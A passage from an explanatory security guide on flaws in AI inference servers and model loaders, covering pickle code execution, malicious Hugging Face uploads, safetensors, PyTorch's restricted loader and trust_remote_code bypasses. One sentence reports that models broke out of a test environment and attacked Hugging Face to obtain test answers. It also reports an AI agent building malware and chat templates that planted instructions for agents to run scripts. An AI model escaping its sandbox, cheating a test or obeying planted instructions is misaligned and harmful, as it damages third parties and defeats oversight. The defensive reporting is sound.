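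In May and July, CERT/CC again reported that it couldn't reach the SGLang maintainers, even though they were changing the code. Operators should follow both the project's release notes and security advisories, because either may be out of date.

### Pickle inside msgpack

LMCache stores KV caches so that several inference servers can share them. In its multiprocess mode, the cache runs as a separate server. Workers contact it over ZeroMQ, on port 5555 by default, using msgpack messages.

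msgpack stores the same basic kinds of data as JSON, along with raw bytes. It also lets developers define extension types for anything else and supply their own function to decode them. One of LMCache's extension types used pickle. As The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains, the server decoded this type while reading a message's arguments, before it checked what sort of message it had received. A single message could therefore run an attacker's code, just as in ShadowMQ.

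The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, on 7 October 2026, when no fixed version existed. It affects LMCache versions from 0.3.9, released a year earlier, to 0.5.5. JFrog's severity score of 9.8 applies when other machines can reach the server. By default, LMCache accepts connections only from its own machine, but the project's Kubernetes example opened the port on every network interface, and its official container images ran the server as root.

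OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) reports that version 0.5.6 has since fixed this by removing pickle and accepting only message types on an allowlist. An advisory of 16 October covers that version. The developers also changed the examples to listen on the local machine and stopped running the containers as root. The new version uses a different message format, so operators should expect to update the cache server and all its workers together.

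OffSeq doesn't mention any new authentication, so the port still needs a firewall. The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user filed six other reports and claimed in one that outsiders could read cached data belonging to different customers. The maintainers had not confirmed these reports when The Hacker News wrote about them. If the claim about cached data is correct, a fix for pickle would not solve that problem.

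Besides `recv_pyobj`, code reviewers have to look for other calls to pickle, including those in functions that decode extension types and in fallbacks for old message formats. The search should cover add-ons too, since vLLM users might install LMCache without thinking of it as a second server.

### A memory error in llama.cpp

llama.cpp is an inference program written in C and C++ that many people use to run models on their own computers. An optional part, the RPC server, spreads a model over several machines. CVE-2026-137567, a critical flaw in this server, has nothing to do with pickle.

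*Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) describes a flaw in llama.cpp's RPC server, which lets clients copy a tensor from one place in memory to another. The server normally checks that the destination lies within the allocated memory, but it skipped this check if the destination tensor had zero elements. The server also gives clients the addresses of its memory buffers, which an attacker could use to choose where the copy landed and then crash the server or possibly run code on it.

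JSON or msgpack would not have helped here, because the server mishandled valid data. The fix is to check the destination every time. Limiting who can connect works against both kinds of flaw, but the RPC server had no authentication.

The developers released the fix, build b12658, two days before the company VulnCheck disclosed the flaw on 26 November. Builds b11450 to b12657 are vulnerable, but only on machines that run the RPC server. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) shows no public exploit or KEV listing. The project's documentation had already described the RPC server as "fragile and insecure" and warned against using it on an open network.

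Faisal reports that this was the component's third critical flaw in about five weeks. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026), an earlier fix rejected one kind of bad input but didn't check other values in the same message, and GitHub automatically closed the report about the remaining problem because nobody had responded. The weaknesses go beyond the RPC server. Underhill's *DEF CON 34* (2026) covers research that found ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, including critical memory errors. Operators who don't need the RPC server should leave it off even after updating.

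### Updating a server and its framework

An inference server is easier to replace than a GPU driver because the operator can prepare a new container image while the old one keeps running. Most of the work is finding compatible versions.

1. Read the advisory against the features in use. Mooncake, which moves KV caches between machines, shows why. OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025) covers a pickle flaw in vLLM's support for it, which the developers fixed in version 0.8.0. OSV's *GHSA-hj4w-hm2g-p6w5* (2025) covers another, fixed only in 0.8.5 and scored at 10.0, yet a vLLM server that doesn't use Mooncake isn't vulnerable. The operator should look at the actual start-up commands and open ports, since a colleague may have switched on a feature that isn't in the documentation.

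2. Choose a version and look for newer advisories about it. The first release to fix a flaw may have others, as SGLang 0.5.10 did. An update for a less serious flaw may also be necessary. A llama.cpp user without the RPC server can ignore the November flaw, but builds before b12604 have another bug that lets anyone who can reach the main server make it hang.

3. Find the matching set. vLLM's releases typically require one exact version of PyTorch, so the operator usually can't install a PyTorch fix alone and has to move to a vLLM release that includes it. Programs that add their own compiled GPU code to PyTorch often need rebuilding as well. LMCache and vLLM also have to match, and both may need patches. Before version 0.30.0, a malformed request could crash vLLM when it used LMCache's multiprocess mode.

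4. Rebuild the image. Installing the fix inside a running container leaves the old version in the image, and the flaw returns when the container restarts. The operator should change the pinned versions, start from a current base image, and record the new image's cryptographic hash so that every machine runs the same one.

5. Test with real models. The test should cover speed, memory use and every feature that customers rely on. Slightly different answers aren't necessarily a fault, because a new version may do the arithmetic in a different order. For a training image, the team should also check that the new framework can open existing checkpoints.

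6. Roll out in stages. All the machines that share one copy of a model should change together, since their processes may not understand messages from another version.

Suppose a company runs twelve copies of a model and needs nine to handle its busiest hour, so it can take three out of service at a time. It updates one copy, watches it for a few hours, then updates the other eleven in four 30-minute rounds, which take two hours. If the copies share an LMCache server whose message format has changed, the company can start a new cache server beside the old one and move each copy to it. The new cache starts empty, so answers will be slower at first.

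Any temporary network restrictions should stay in place until the last old copy is gone. The operator also has to update the settings that start extra copies when demand rises, or those copies may run the vulnerable image.

### When there is no patch

LMCache users waited nine days for a fix after the flaw became public, and SGLang users sometimes waited longer. The measures below are in a sensible order if the vulnerable feature has to stay on. If nobody needs it, turning it off should come first.

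1. Bind the port to a private interface. A server whose processes all run on one machine should use the local address, 127.0.0.1. For several machines, the operator should choose an address on a private network and then check which addresses the server is really listening on. SGLang and PyTorch both ignored the configured address, though vLLM's developers have since worked around PyTorch's behaviour, according to OSV's *GHSA-hjq4-87xh-g4fv*. On Linux, the command `ss -ltnp` lists the listening ports and the programs that opened them.

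2. Restrict the network. A firewall should let only the machines that share the work reach the internal ports. For the public port, vLLM's guide recommends a reverse proxy, a program that stands in front of the server and passes on only approved kinds of request. JFrog cautions that a firewall reduces the risk without removing it, since any machine that can still connect can run code.

3. Add authentication. Operators can rarely add it to a server's internal messages without changing the code. They can, however, send the traffic through an encrypted tunnel that accepts only machines with the right key. A tunnel keeps out strangers but doesn't stop an attacker who has already taken over one of those machines. An API key for the public port offers no protection here, because the internal ports don't check it.

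4. Switch the feature off. LMCache opens no port when it runs inside a single vLLM process, and SGLang users can disable multimodal generation or the separate encoder. This removes the vulnerable code from use, but the service may become slower or lose functions that customers want.

5. Drop root rights. Running the server as an ordinary user doesn't prevent a break-in, but it makes it harder for the attacker to take over the machine. The container shouldn't have access to the Docker socket or hold cloud credentials that the server doesn't need. An attacker could still copy the model and read users' prompts, because the server itself needs access to both.

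The operator should also look for signs that someone got in before these measures were taken. For SGLang, Orca suggests watching for a command shell or download tool started by the server's process, and for connections to unfamiliar outside addresses. If either appears without an innocent explanation, the operator should rebuild the machine and replace every password and key the server could read.

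## How loading a model file can run code

An attacker has to reach one of an inference server's ports to exploit pickle in its messages, but only has to get someone to load a model file that contains the same kind of instructions.

The evidence for this threat varies in strength. A demonstrated flaw means researchers have made an attack work, usually on their own machines. A malicious file in a public repository shows that someone tried to attack others, or at least published the means to do so, but not that anyone loaded it. A confirmed compromise means the attack worked on someone who hadn't agreed to it. News reports often confuse the last two by counting downloads as victims.

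### Why pickle needs to call functions

Plain numbers and text are easy to save and restore, but some Python objects can't be restored just by copying their contents. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tensor object that stores only the name of the file holding its weights. To restore it, Python has to call the function that reads that file. The object's class can specify this call in a method named `__reduce__`, which returns the function and its arguments. Pickle writes the function's name and the arguments to the pickle file when saving the object, then calls the function when loading it.

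A pickle is therefore a short program, and Python includes a small interpreter to run it. The interpreter is a stack machine, which keeps its working values in a pile and mostly adds or removes them at the top. Most instructions only put simple values on the stack. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, sort the ones that matter for security into three groups:

- Import instructions take the name of a module and of something inside it, such as a function, and put that function on the stack.
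- Invoke instructions call a function, or create an object of some class, with arguments taken from the stack.
- Alter instructions change an existing object, for example by adding an item to a list. The object can be one that Python itself relies on, outside the model.

Ordinary models use all three, but Python's standard interpreter lets a file import almost anything installed on the machine. Python comes with functions that run operating-system commands, so an attacker only needs to name one of them in the file and supply a command, without including any Python code.

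### A pickle that prints a word

Suppose a class has a `__reduce__` method that returns Python's `print` function and the word "hello". Saving an object of this class produces a file of less than 50 bytes. Python's `pickletools` module can list the file's instructions without executing them. Leaving out a few bookkeeping instructions, the list looks like this:

| Instruction | What the interpreter does | Stack afterwards |
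|---|---|---|
| `SHORT_BINUNICODE 'builtins'` | Adds the module's name | `'builtins'` |
| `SHORT_BINUNICODE 'print'` | Adds the function's name | `'builtins'`, `'print'` |
| `STACK_GLOBAL` | Removes both names and imports the function | the `print` function |
| `SHORT_BINUNICODE 'hello'` | Adds the word | the `print` function, `'hello'` |
| `TUPLE1` | Wraps the word in a list of arguments | the `print` function, `('hello',)` |
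| `REDUCE` | Calls the function with those arguments | `None` |
| `STOP` | Returns the top value to the program | empty |

The word appears on the screen at `REDUCE`, while Python is still loading the file. `print` returns the empty value `None`, so the program gets `None` instead of a model. A program that expected a model would probably then crash, but the function has already run. A pickle can also contain a working model alongside such a call, in which case nothing looks wrong.

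Testing a model's answers for signs of tampering therefore comes too late. Loading can also fail after harmful code has already run. The security company ReversingLabs made a pickle that writes a small text file when loaded, then damaged the pickle near its end. Python reported an error when loading it, but only after the text file had been written.

### Where pickles turn up

A PyTorch file, which usually ends in `.pt`, `.pth` or `.bin`, is normally a ZIP archive that contains the raw numbers and a pickle describing how to assemble them into tensors. PyTorch's `torch.load` function opens the archive and interprets the pickle. Qin and colleagues note that PyTorch can also find pickles in TAR archives. NVIDIA's NeMo framework stores its checkpoints in TAR archives that contain a pickle-based file.

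Joblib is a Python library that many people use to save models made with scikit-learn, a library for classical machine learning. Its files are pickles with large arrays stored among the instructions. NumPy's `.npy` files usually contain only numbers and a short header, but NumPy uses pickle if an array holds arbitrary Python objects. NumPy refuses to load such an array by default, so the risk comes from scripts that set `allow_pickle=True`, which people often add just to get past the error message.

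File extensions don't reliably indicate whether a file contains a pickle. Qin and colleagues examined 10,125 files whose extensions suggested they might contain one, and found that 580 could be loaded without a pickle.

Pickle is becoming less common in new models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickles in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Qin and colleagues found them in only 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The teams identified pickles differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Older models stay in use for years, though. In the earlier study, repositories that offered only pickles still had more than 400 million downloads a month.

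### Python code shipped with a model

Hugging Face's transformers library contains code for the common model designs. For an unusual model, the repository can include the missing code as Python files and point to them from `auto_map` in `config.json`. The library imports those files before it reads any weights, and importing a Python file executes it, so a repository can run code this way even if all its weights are in safetensors.

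The `trust_remote_code` setting is supposed to keep such code from running without the user's consent, but the vLLM flaw CVE-2026-22807 bypassed it. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three CVEs with a similar effect in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. In June, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) had reported on another flaw that let malicious models run code. All these flaws have been demonstrated, and refusing custom code would not have protected a user from the first four.

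### Keras layers, templates and parsers

Keras, a framework for building neural networks, lets developers include a Lambda layer, which applies any Python function they choose. Keras's older H5 format can store the compiled function in the model file. While rebuilding the model, Keras may call the function to work out the shape of the layer's output. It also calls the function for each prediction. JFrog points out that malicious code in a model can run at either stage, depending on the model's format.

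JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* adds that the transformers library accepts only the weights of such models, not their layers. The danger comes from opening the whole file with Keras itself. Kellas and colleagues also list TorchScript, a PyTorch format, as one that can execute code when loaded. They say attackers could also abuse some operations in ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel format, but they knew of no real attacks that had done so.

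Chat models come with a template, a short program in a language called Jinja that arranges a conversation in the form the model expects. If a Python server renders the template with ordinary Jinja, a malicious template can reach Python functions and run commands. The transformers library renders templates in a sandbox meant to prevent this. The commands usually run when the first request arrives rather than when the weights load. llama.cpp and other C++ programs use template engines that don't run on Python, so a malicious template can't run commands directly, but it can still add instructions to the conversation that the user never sees.

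Settings in a data file can also expose other files on the machine that loads it. HDF5, the general file format that H5 models use, allows a file to refer to data stored in another file on the same machine. A program that follows the reference may return the contents of a file the attacker chose, such as one containing passwords. This does not run any code, but an attacker who obtains a password this way may not need to run any.

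Even a format with no instructions needs a parser, and parsers can have memory errors. A GGUF file, the usual format for llama.cpp, begins with a header that gives the number and size of its tensors. A parser that miscalculates how much memory the tensors need can make an out-of-bounds write like those in GPU drivers. The memory error in PyTorch's restricted loader is a demonstrated flaw of this general kind. Attacks on parsers are harder to build than malicious pickles because they usually depend on the exact version of the program and how it arranges its memory. None of the malicious uploads below is known to have used a parser attack.

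### Malicious uploads in 2024 and 2025

In 2024 JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, which it had found with a scanner that examined new uploads several times a day. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, 95% were PyTorch models and the rest were Keras.

JFrog said it counted only models with "real, harmful payloads", but later in the same post said most of the payloads were attempts by researchers and bug hunters to show that code would run. One just opened the calculator on a Mac. The two statements are compatible only if "harmful" covers any payload that executes. JFrog didn't count the tests separately, so the number of real attacks is unknown, but it was probably well below 100.

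The most serious example was a PyTorch model called `baller423/goober2`. Loading it opened a reverse shell to an address on a South Korean research network, so the uploader may have been a researcher. A similar model, `star23/baller13`, connected to a commercial data center, but its description included a warning not to download it. JFrog rightly objected that a test does not need to connect to a working outside address.

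These files were malicious, but there is no confirmed compromise. JFrog let a decoy machine connect to the attacker's server, but no commands arrived and the connection ended after a day. Users had reported another of star23's models as malicious, and JFrog inferred that they were victims. Their reports are weak evidence of this, since someone can notice a suspicious file without loading it.

Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog count of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million, or about one in 2,500. The count doesn't separate attacks from tests either.

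In February 2025 ReversingLabs described two more repositories, in a case it named nullifAI. Each contained PyTorch files with a reverse shell at the start of the pickle. The pickle was broken shortly after that point, so loading a file would open the shell and then fail. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked the files as unsafe.

They were unlikely to catch ordinary users. The uploader had packed them in a format that `torch.load` can't open, so a victim would have had to unpack them first, and neither repository imitated a popular model. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a proof of concept than an attack, and it named no victims. It reported them on 20 January to Hugging Face, which removed them within 24 hours.

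### Fake models and poisoned templates in 2026

Kellas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face used pickle. Several malicious uploads found in 2026 used other methods, and some depended on people running a program themselves.

On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter under the name `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the instructions were to run a script called `loader.py` or, on Windows, `start.bat`. The script faked model training while it downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other files from Windows machines. The attack did not involve loading a model file, so a safer file format would not have prevented it.

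The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers the number almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository, all but ten had names that looked automatically generated and followed one of two patterns. Some people may well have run the script, but HiddenLayer doesn't identify or count any. It advises anyone who did to wipe the machine and replace every password stored on it.

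In October, Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* a group of fake copies of Qwen2, a Chinese language model, that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. One of the most popular copies contained no model. Here too, malicious files were found, but their popularity on Hugging Face doesn't prove that many machines ran the miner.

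A fake Llama model that appeared on 24 November used three of the routes to code execution. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises JFrog's research, says an AI agent directed by an unidentified person built and uploaded it. The same payload was in Python files shipped with the model and in two pickles, and the chat template was written to break out of Jinja's sandbox. The payload collected passwords and keys from the server's environment variables and uploaded them to a Hugging Face repository the attacker controlled.

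Fourteen seconds after the upload, the payload ran on the agent's own machine during a test and published the agent's OpenAI key and database password. Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. ThreatRoundup reports that JFrog found no data stolen from anyone but the attacker.

Two days later a researcher who publishes as Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for malicious GGUF files and found five. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) attributes two of the five to an account called Mir2k. Both had a Windows remote-access program attached after the last tensor. Software such as llama.cpp never reads that part of the file, so loading the model doesn't start the program.

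The attacker relied on the template instead. On 26 November Mir2k changed it so that the model began every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If the user copied and ran that line, it would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it. The other three models came from an account called timdedid. Their templates inserted a false instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script when a user's message contained a certain phrase. That could work without the user's help if the agent had permission to run commands.

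The "2400+ victims" in the title are 2,428 downloads, and Düzgün acknowledges that fewer people may have been affected. The two Mir2k models account for 1,946 of those downloads. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that copies downloaded before 26 November contain the hidden program but not the template that tells users to run it. Düzgün counted the downloads on 27 November, so only about a day's worth of Mir2k downloads could have included both. Nobody has reported the program running on any machine.

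The scan looked for tampering in GGUF files, not for malicious pickles or Python code, so Hugging Face may have hosted other malicious models besides these five. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310, so Düzgün found about one malicious repository in 45,000. Faisal also reports that Hugging Face has disabled the five models but a copy of one remained on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

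### A confirmed break-in through a dataset

The clearest compromise of 2026 was at Hugging Face, where the malicious file was a dataset rather than a model. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker used the file to run code on a machine that processed users' datasets, then took control of the underlying server, stole cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters.

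Hugging Face first said the attacker got in through a dataset loader that ran remote code and through a template in a dataset's configuration. The security company Elastic, using a more detailed account that Hugging Face published on 27 July, says the first route was actually HDF5's feature for referring to other files. The attacker used this feature to read the processing program's source code and secrets from its environment, then put code in a Jinja template, and the program ran that code.

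OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test of their hacking skills. According to Elastic, the only customer content the models accessed was solutions to such tests, in five datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or software packages. It closed both routes, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials.

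The dataset attack worked on a background machine used only to convert files. Many organisations have similar machines for converting, previewing or testing models, and may overlook them because no customer sends them prompts. But these machines constantly open files from strangers, so their loaders need patching as urgently as those on a public inference server.

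## Loading models safely

The surest protection against code in a model file is a format that cannot store code. If a model is available only as a pickle, a restricted loader can limit which functions the file may call. Requiring the user's permission before running a model's code is a weaker protection, because the library has to check for that permission on every path that can load code. In 2026 researchers found several paths where Hugging Face's libraries failed to check for it.

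### What a safetensors file contains

Hugging Face created safetensors to replace pickle for storing weights. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, a file has three parts:

- The first 8 bytes hold a whole number, which is the length of the header.
- The header is JSON text. It gives each tensor's name, number type and dimensions, and the positions where its data begins and ends.
- The rest of the file is the tensors' raw data.

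A tutorial on Zenn, a site for programmers, describes the file of a small language model called SmolLM-135M. The file's first 8 bytes give a header length of 30,368, so the tensor data begins 30,376 bytes into the file. The first tensor listed in the header is a table of 49,152 rows and 576 columns, with four bytes for each number. It should therefore take up 49,152 × 576 × 4 = 113,246,208 bytes, which matches the position given in the header, 0 to 113,246,208.

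A program can load this table without calling any function that the file's author chose. The format has no instruction for importing or running anything, and the header can include notes only as pairs of text strings.

Hugging Face's own reader also checks tensor sizes. Its source code on docs.rs defines errors for a tensor whose dimensions don't match its data, and for dimensions so large that multiplying them causes an overflow, the mistake behind some GPU driver flaws. Every byte after the header must belong to exactly one tensor, so the reader would reject a file with a Windows program attached after the last tensor, as in Mir2k's GGUF trick. The header cannot exceed 100 MB, which stops an attacker from tying up a server with an enormous one.

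The safetensors reader is small enough to examine thoroughly. Hugging Face said it had about 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for the HDF5 library. Kellas and colleagues note that safetensors has passed independent security audits. But other programs have their own readers, and Hugging Face warns that some may not enforce all of the format's rules.

The format doesn't restrict the numbers. A file can contain infinities or invalid values that make a model produce nonsense, and someone can train a model to misbehave and publish it in a valid file.

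Safetensors covers only the weights. A repository can still include Python files, a chat template and a `config.json` that changes how a library behaves. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 with an extra pickle file that recorded the training settings. Meta's Llama 3.1 was available in safetensors with a pickle copy beside it. Users of the transformers library can set `use_safetensors=True` so that loading fails if the weights aren't in safetensors format.

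### Why pickle persists

Pickle is much rarer in new models than in old ones, but many of the old ones are popular. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models that Kellas and colleagues surveyed came only as pickles. So did more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. Repositories that offered both pickle and safetensors had 1.7 billion downloads a month, but that figure is a poor measure of how many people loaded a pickle, since the transformers library loads safetensors when both are available.

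Pickle files remain common partly out of habit. PyTorch, which most developers use, saves models with pickle by default. Converting a model to safetensors can also fail, or break programs that expect the old file, so owners often keep the pickle file after adding a safetensors copy. Pickle can store almost any Python object, such as a custom dictionary of labels, whereas safetensors stores only tensors and short notes.

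Safetensors has become more widely used partly because it is fast. Each GPU's process can read just the tensors it needs, which cut the time to load BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight GPUs from ten minutes to 45 seconds. In April 2026 the project moved to the PyTorch Foundation, which also hosts vLLM and Ray. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says the two teams are working on using the format within PyTorch. If PyTorch, the main source of new pickle files, adopts the format as its default for saving models, far fewer pickle files will be created, but existing ones will remain in use for years.

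### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's `torch.load` function has an option called `weights_only`, which replaces Python's pickle interpreter with a stricter one. The stricter interpreter checks each function or class named in the file against an allowlist, mostly of the things needed to rebuild tensors. If a name isn't on the list, loading stops with an error before that function or class can be called. Developers can add names to the list, but they have to judge for themselves which are safe.

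In April 2025 a researcher showed that a file could run code even with this option on. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, was in PyTorch's support for an old TAR-based format. Red Hat's *PyTorch* (2025) explains that PyTorch had no safe way to load such files and loaded them unsafely even when the user had asked for safe loading. The original advisory, in OSV's *PyTorch*, notes that PyTorch's documentation had described the option as safe.

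vLLM's developers had also believed this, and had fixed a flaw in vLLM, CVE-2025-24357, by switching the option on. Corgea's *Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch < 2.6.0* records that this fix did not solve the problem on older versions of PyTorch. An operator who had installed the patched version of vLLM could still have been attacked through an older version of PyTorch.

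PyTorch 2.6.0 fixes the flaw by refusing TAR-format files when the option is on. The fix is only a few lines long, as Fedora's backport to PyTorch 2.5.1 shows. One of PyTorch's automated tests had opened an old TAR file with the option on and expected it to work, so the dangerous combination was visible in the test code. The developers changed the test to expect an error.

According to the new error message, loading will probably succeed with `weights_only` off, but this can run code and is only for files from a trusted source. That is accurate, but a user in a hurry may follow only the first half. Fedora's version dates from December 2025, eight months after the advisory, and is still numbered 2.5.1, so scanners may wrongly flag it as vulnerable.

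PyTorch 2.6 switched `weights_only` on by default. This protects people who don't know about the option, but it stopped some legitimate models from loading. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles and found that 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one file the restricted loader would refuse. Many of the refused functions came from ordinary libraries such as NumPy and transformers. The developers of flair, a text-analysis library, responded by turning the option off in its code. An operator who relies on the new default should therefore search installed libraries for `weights_only=False`.

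Researchers have since found other ways around the restricted loader. Exploiting the memory error CVE-2026-24747 didn't require any function the loader forbids. According to OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the error arose because the loader applied an instruction meant for dictionaries to other kinds of object and didn't check that a tensor's stated size matched its data. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed both problems. CISA's analysts had recorded no exploitation by 30 January 2026, three days after publication, according to GCVE's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026).

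OSV's entry lists the package as `pytorch` rather than `torch` and includes only versions 0.1.2 and 1.0.2, so a scanner that uses this entry alone would not flag PyTorch 2.9.

Comparitech's *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* describes research from Black Hat Asia 2026 in which TorchScript files reached another memory flaw with the option on. The allowlist still blocks the simple attacks found in most malicious uploads. It can't protect against errors in the loader's code, so operators should use PyTorch 2.10.0 or later and keep it updated.

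### PickleBall

A single allowlist for every model will be too short for some libraries. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to produce a separate list for each library. It analyzes the library's source code without running it to work out what a legitimate model would need.

The analysis starts from the class of object that the library returns when it loads a model. If the class has no `__reduce__` method, PickleBall allows files to import the class, then examines its subclasses and the types of everything it contains. Otherwise, PickleBall finds the function that `__reduce__` returns and allows files to import and call it. The analysis continues until there are no new classes to examine.

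For example, if a library has a `Model` class that contains a `Tensor`, and the tensor's `__reduce__` method returns a function for reading weights, a file may import `Model` and may import and call that function. It may not import or call Python's function for running operating-system commands, because nothing in a `Model` uses it.

When someone loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module and enforces the list. If a file imports something that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes an inert object and continues loading. It raises an error only if the file or the program later tries to use that object. This lets a model load when the blocked item is only a leftover record of its training.

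The researchers tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models and 252 benign ones from 16 libraries. Scanners had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two. PickleBall and PyTorch's restricted loader both blocked all 84. PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the benign models, and PyTorch's loader loaded 62.3%. The benign models that PickleBall loaded gave the same answers as they did with an unrestricted loader.

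| Library | Benign models | Loaded with `weights_only` | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven others | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| **Total** | **252** | **157** | **201** |

In this test, PyTorch's loader accepted either all of a library's models or none, so PickleBall's advantage comes entirely from four libraries whose models PyTorch's loader rejected. Most of PickleBall's failures were with the two YOLO libraries, which recognise objects in images. Their files refer to the same class by different names, such as `models.common.Conv` in place of `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, and PickleBall didn't match the two, which looks fixable.

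The 100% blocking rate is limited evidence of PickleBall's security, because none of the attackers had designed a file to get past it. Its lists also permit far more than the benign models needed. For each library, they allowed between 767 and 1,816 imports and at least 61 callable functions, while the benign models used at most 63 imports and 11 functions. An attacker might be able to combine permitted functions to do harm. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack on PickleBall but don't rule one out.

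PickleBall adds a median delay of 0.42 milliseconds per load and takes less than 30 seconds to analyse a library. Preparing the source code is harder, because five of the 16 libraries needed manual edits of about 10 to 100 lines each before the analysis would work. PickleBall also trusts the library itself and ignores any Python files that come with the model.

### Settings that ask for permission

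Some models need Python code that no safe file format can replace, so users depend on the `trust_remote_code` setting to block code they haven't approved. vLLM and at least one other program failed to check that setting.

CVE-2026-4372, a flaw in Hugging Face's transformers library that became public in May, was in the code that reads `config.json`. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* explains that the library copied every field in the file into its own settings, including private ones that a model's author was not supposed to control. One private setting could name a second repository, supposedly containing faster GPU code. The library downloaded and imported that repository's Python package, which ran its code, without checking `trust_remote_code`. The developers had guarded only the public version of the setting.

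Version 5.3.0 ignores two dangerous private fields and requires the user's permission for GPU code from outside an official Hugging Face collection. The permission requirement is the stronger change because it works even if an attacker finds another way to name a repository. Pluto Security points out that ignoring specific fields is a denylist, which protects only against fields that somebody thought of.

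The attack worked only if the user had installed the optional `kernels` package. Pluto Security counted 232 million downloads of vulnerable transformers versions over about six months, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`. The smaller number better indicates how many installations were at risk, although these were often on GPU machines with valuable data and credentials.

Sources also disagree about which versions have the flaw. Pluto Security traces it to version 4.56.0, while OSV's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security's account is more convincing because it identifies the change that introduced the vulnerable code.

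Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March, nine days after Pluto Security's report, but the release notes listed "a security vulnerability" only among routine repairs. The CVE appeared 81 days later, and until then scanners had no entry to match. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) dates Pluto Security's public account to 4 June. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

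Another transformers flaw let a model's author override a user's security setting. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) covers the code for loading LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. When loading some of the model's parts, transformers 5.2.0 read `trust_remote_code` from the model's `config.json`. An author who set it to true there could run code on a user's machine even if the user had set it to false.

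The three diffusers CVEs came out in May, and Zafran, a security company, published a full account in July. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, trace all three to one mistake. The library checked for permission while downloading a repository but loaded the code in a later step, which sometimes found code the check had missed.

- In CVE-2026-44827, the two steps looked for custom code under different file names. If the user hadn't named any custom code, the loading step turned Python's empty value into text and looked for a file with that name. The check didn't look for that file, so an attacker could put code there.
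- CVE-2026-45804 is a race like those in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The library fetched the configuration in one request and the other files in another, about 0.3 seconds later. A repository's owner could swap in malicious files between the two.
- CVE-2026-44513 covers three related cases. In one, the library checked the file list of the wrong repository. In the other two, the user loaded a model from a local folder, so the download step and its check never ran.

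A popular repository gives an attacker many chances to win the race. If people make 10,000 new downloads a day, spread evenly, then on average 10,000 × 0.3 ÷ 86,400 = 0.035 of them are between the two requests at any moment. An attacker who kept swapping the files would therefore catch someone about once in 29 tries.

diffusers 0.38.0 fixed all three at the end of April. OSV's *Diffusers has a `trust_remote_code` bypass via `custom_pipeline` and local custom components* (2026) explains that the check is now in the one function through which all custom code has to pass. That is a better design than adding a check to each path, because developers who add a new path later will get the check automatically.

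Zaban and Shani found a related weakness in transformers that affects people who do give permission. The library could fetch the configuration from one version of a repository and the Python code from a newer one, so a user who had read and approved the code might run different code. The library prints a warning when this happens but runs the code anyway.

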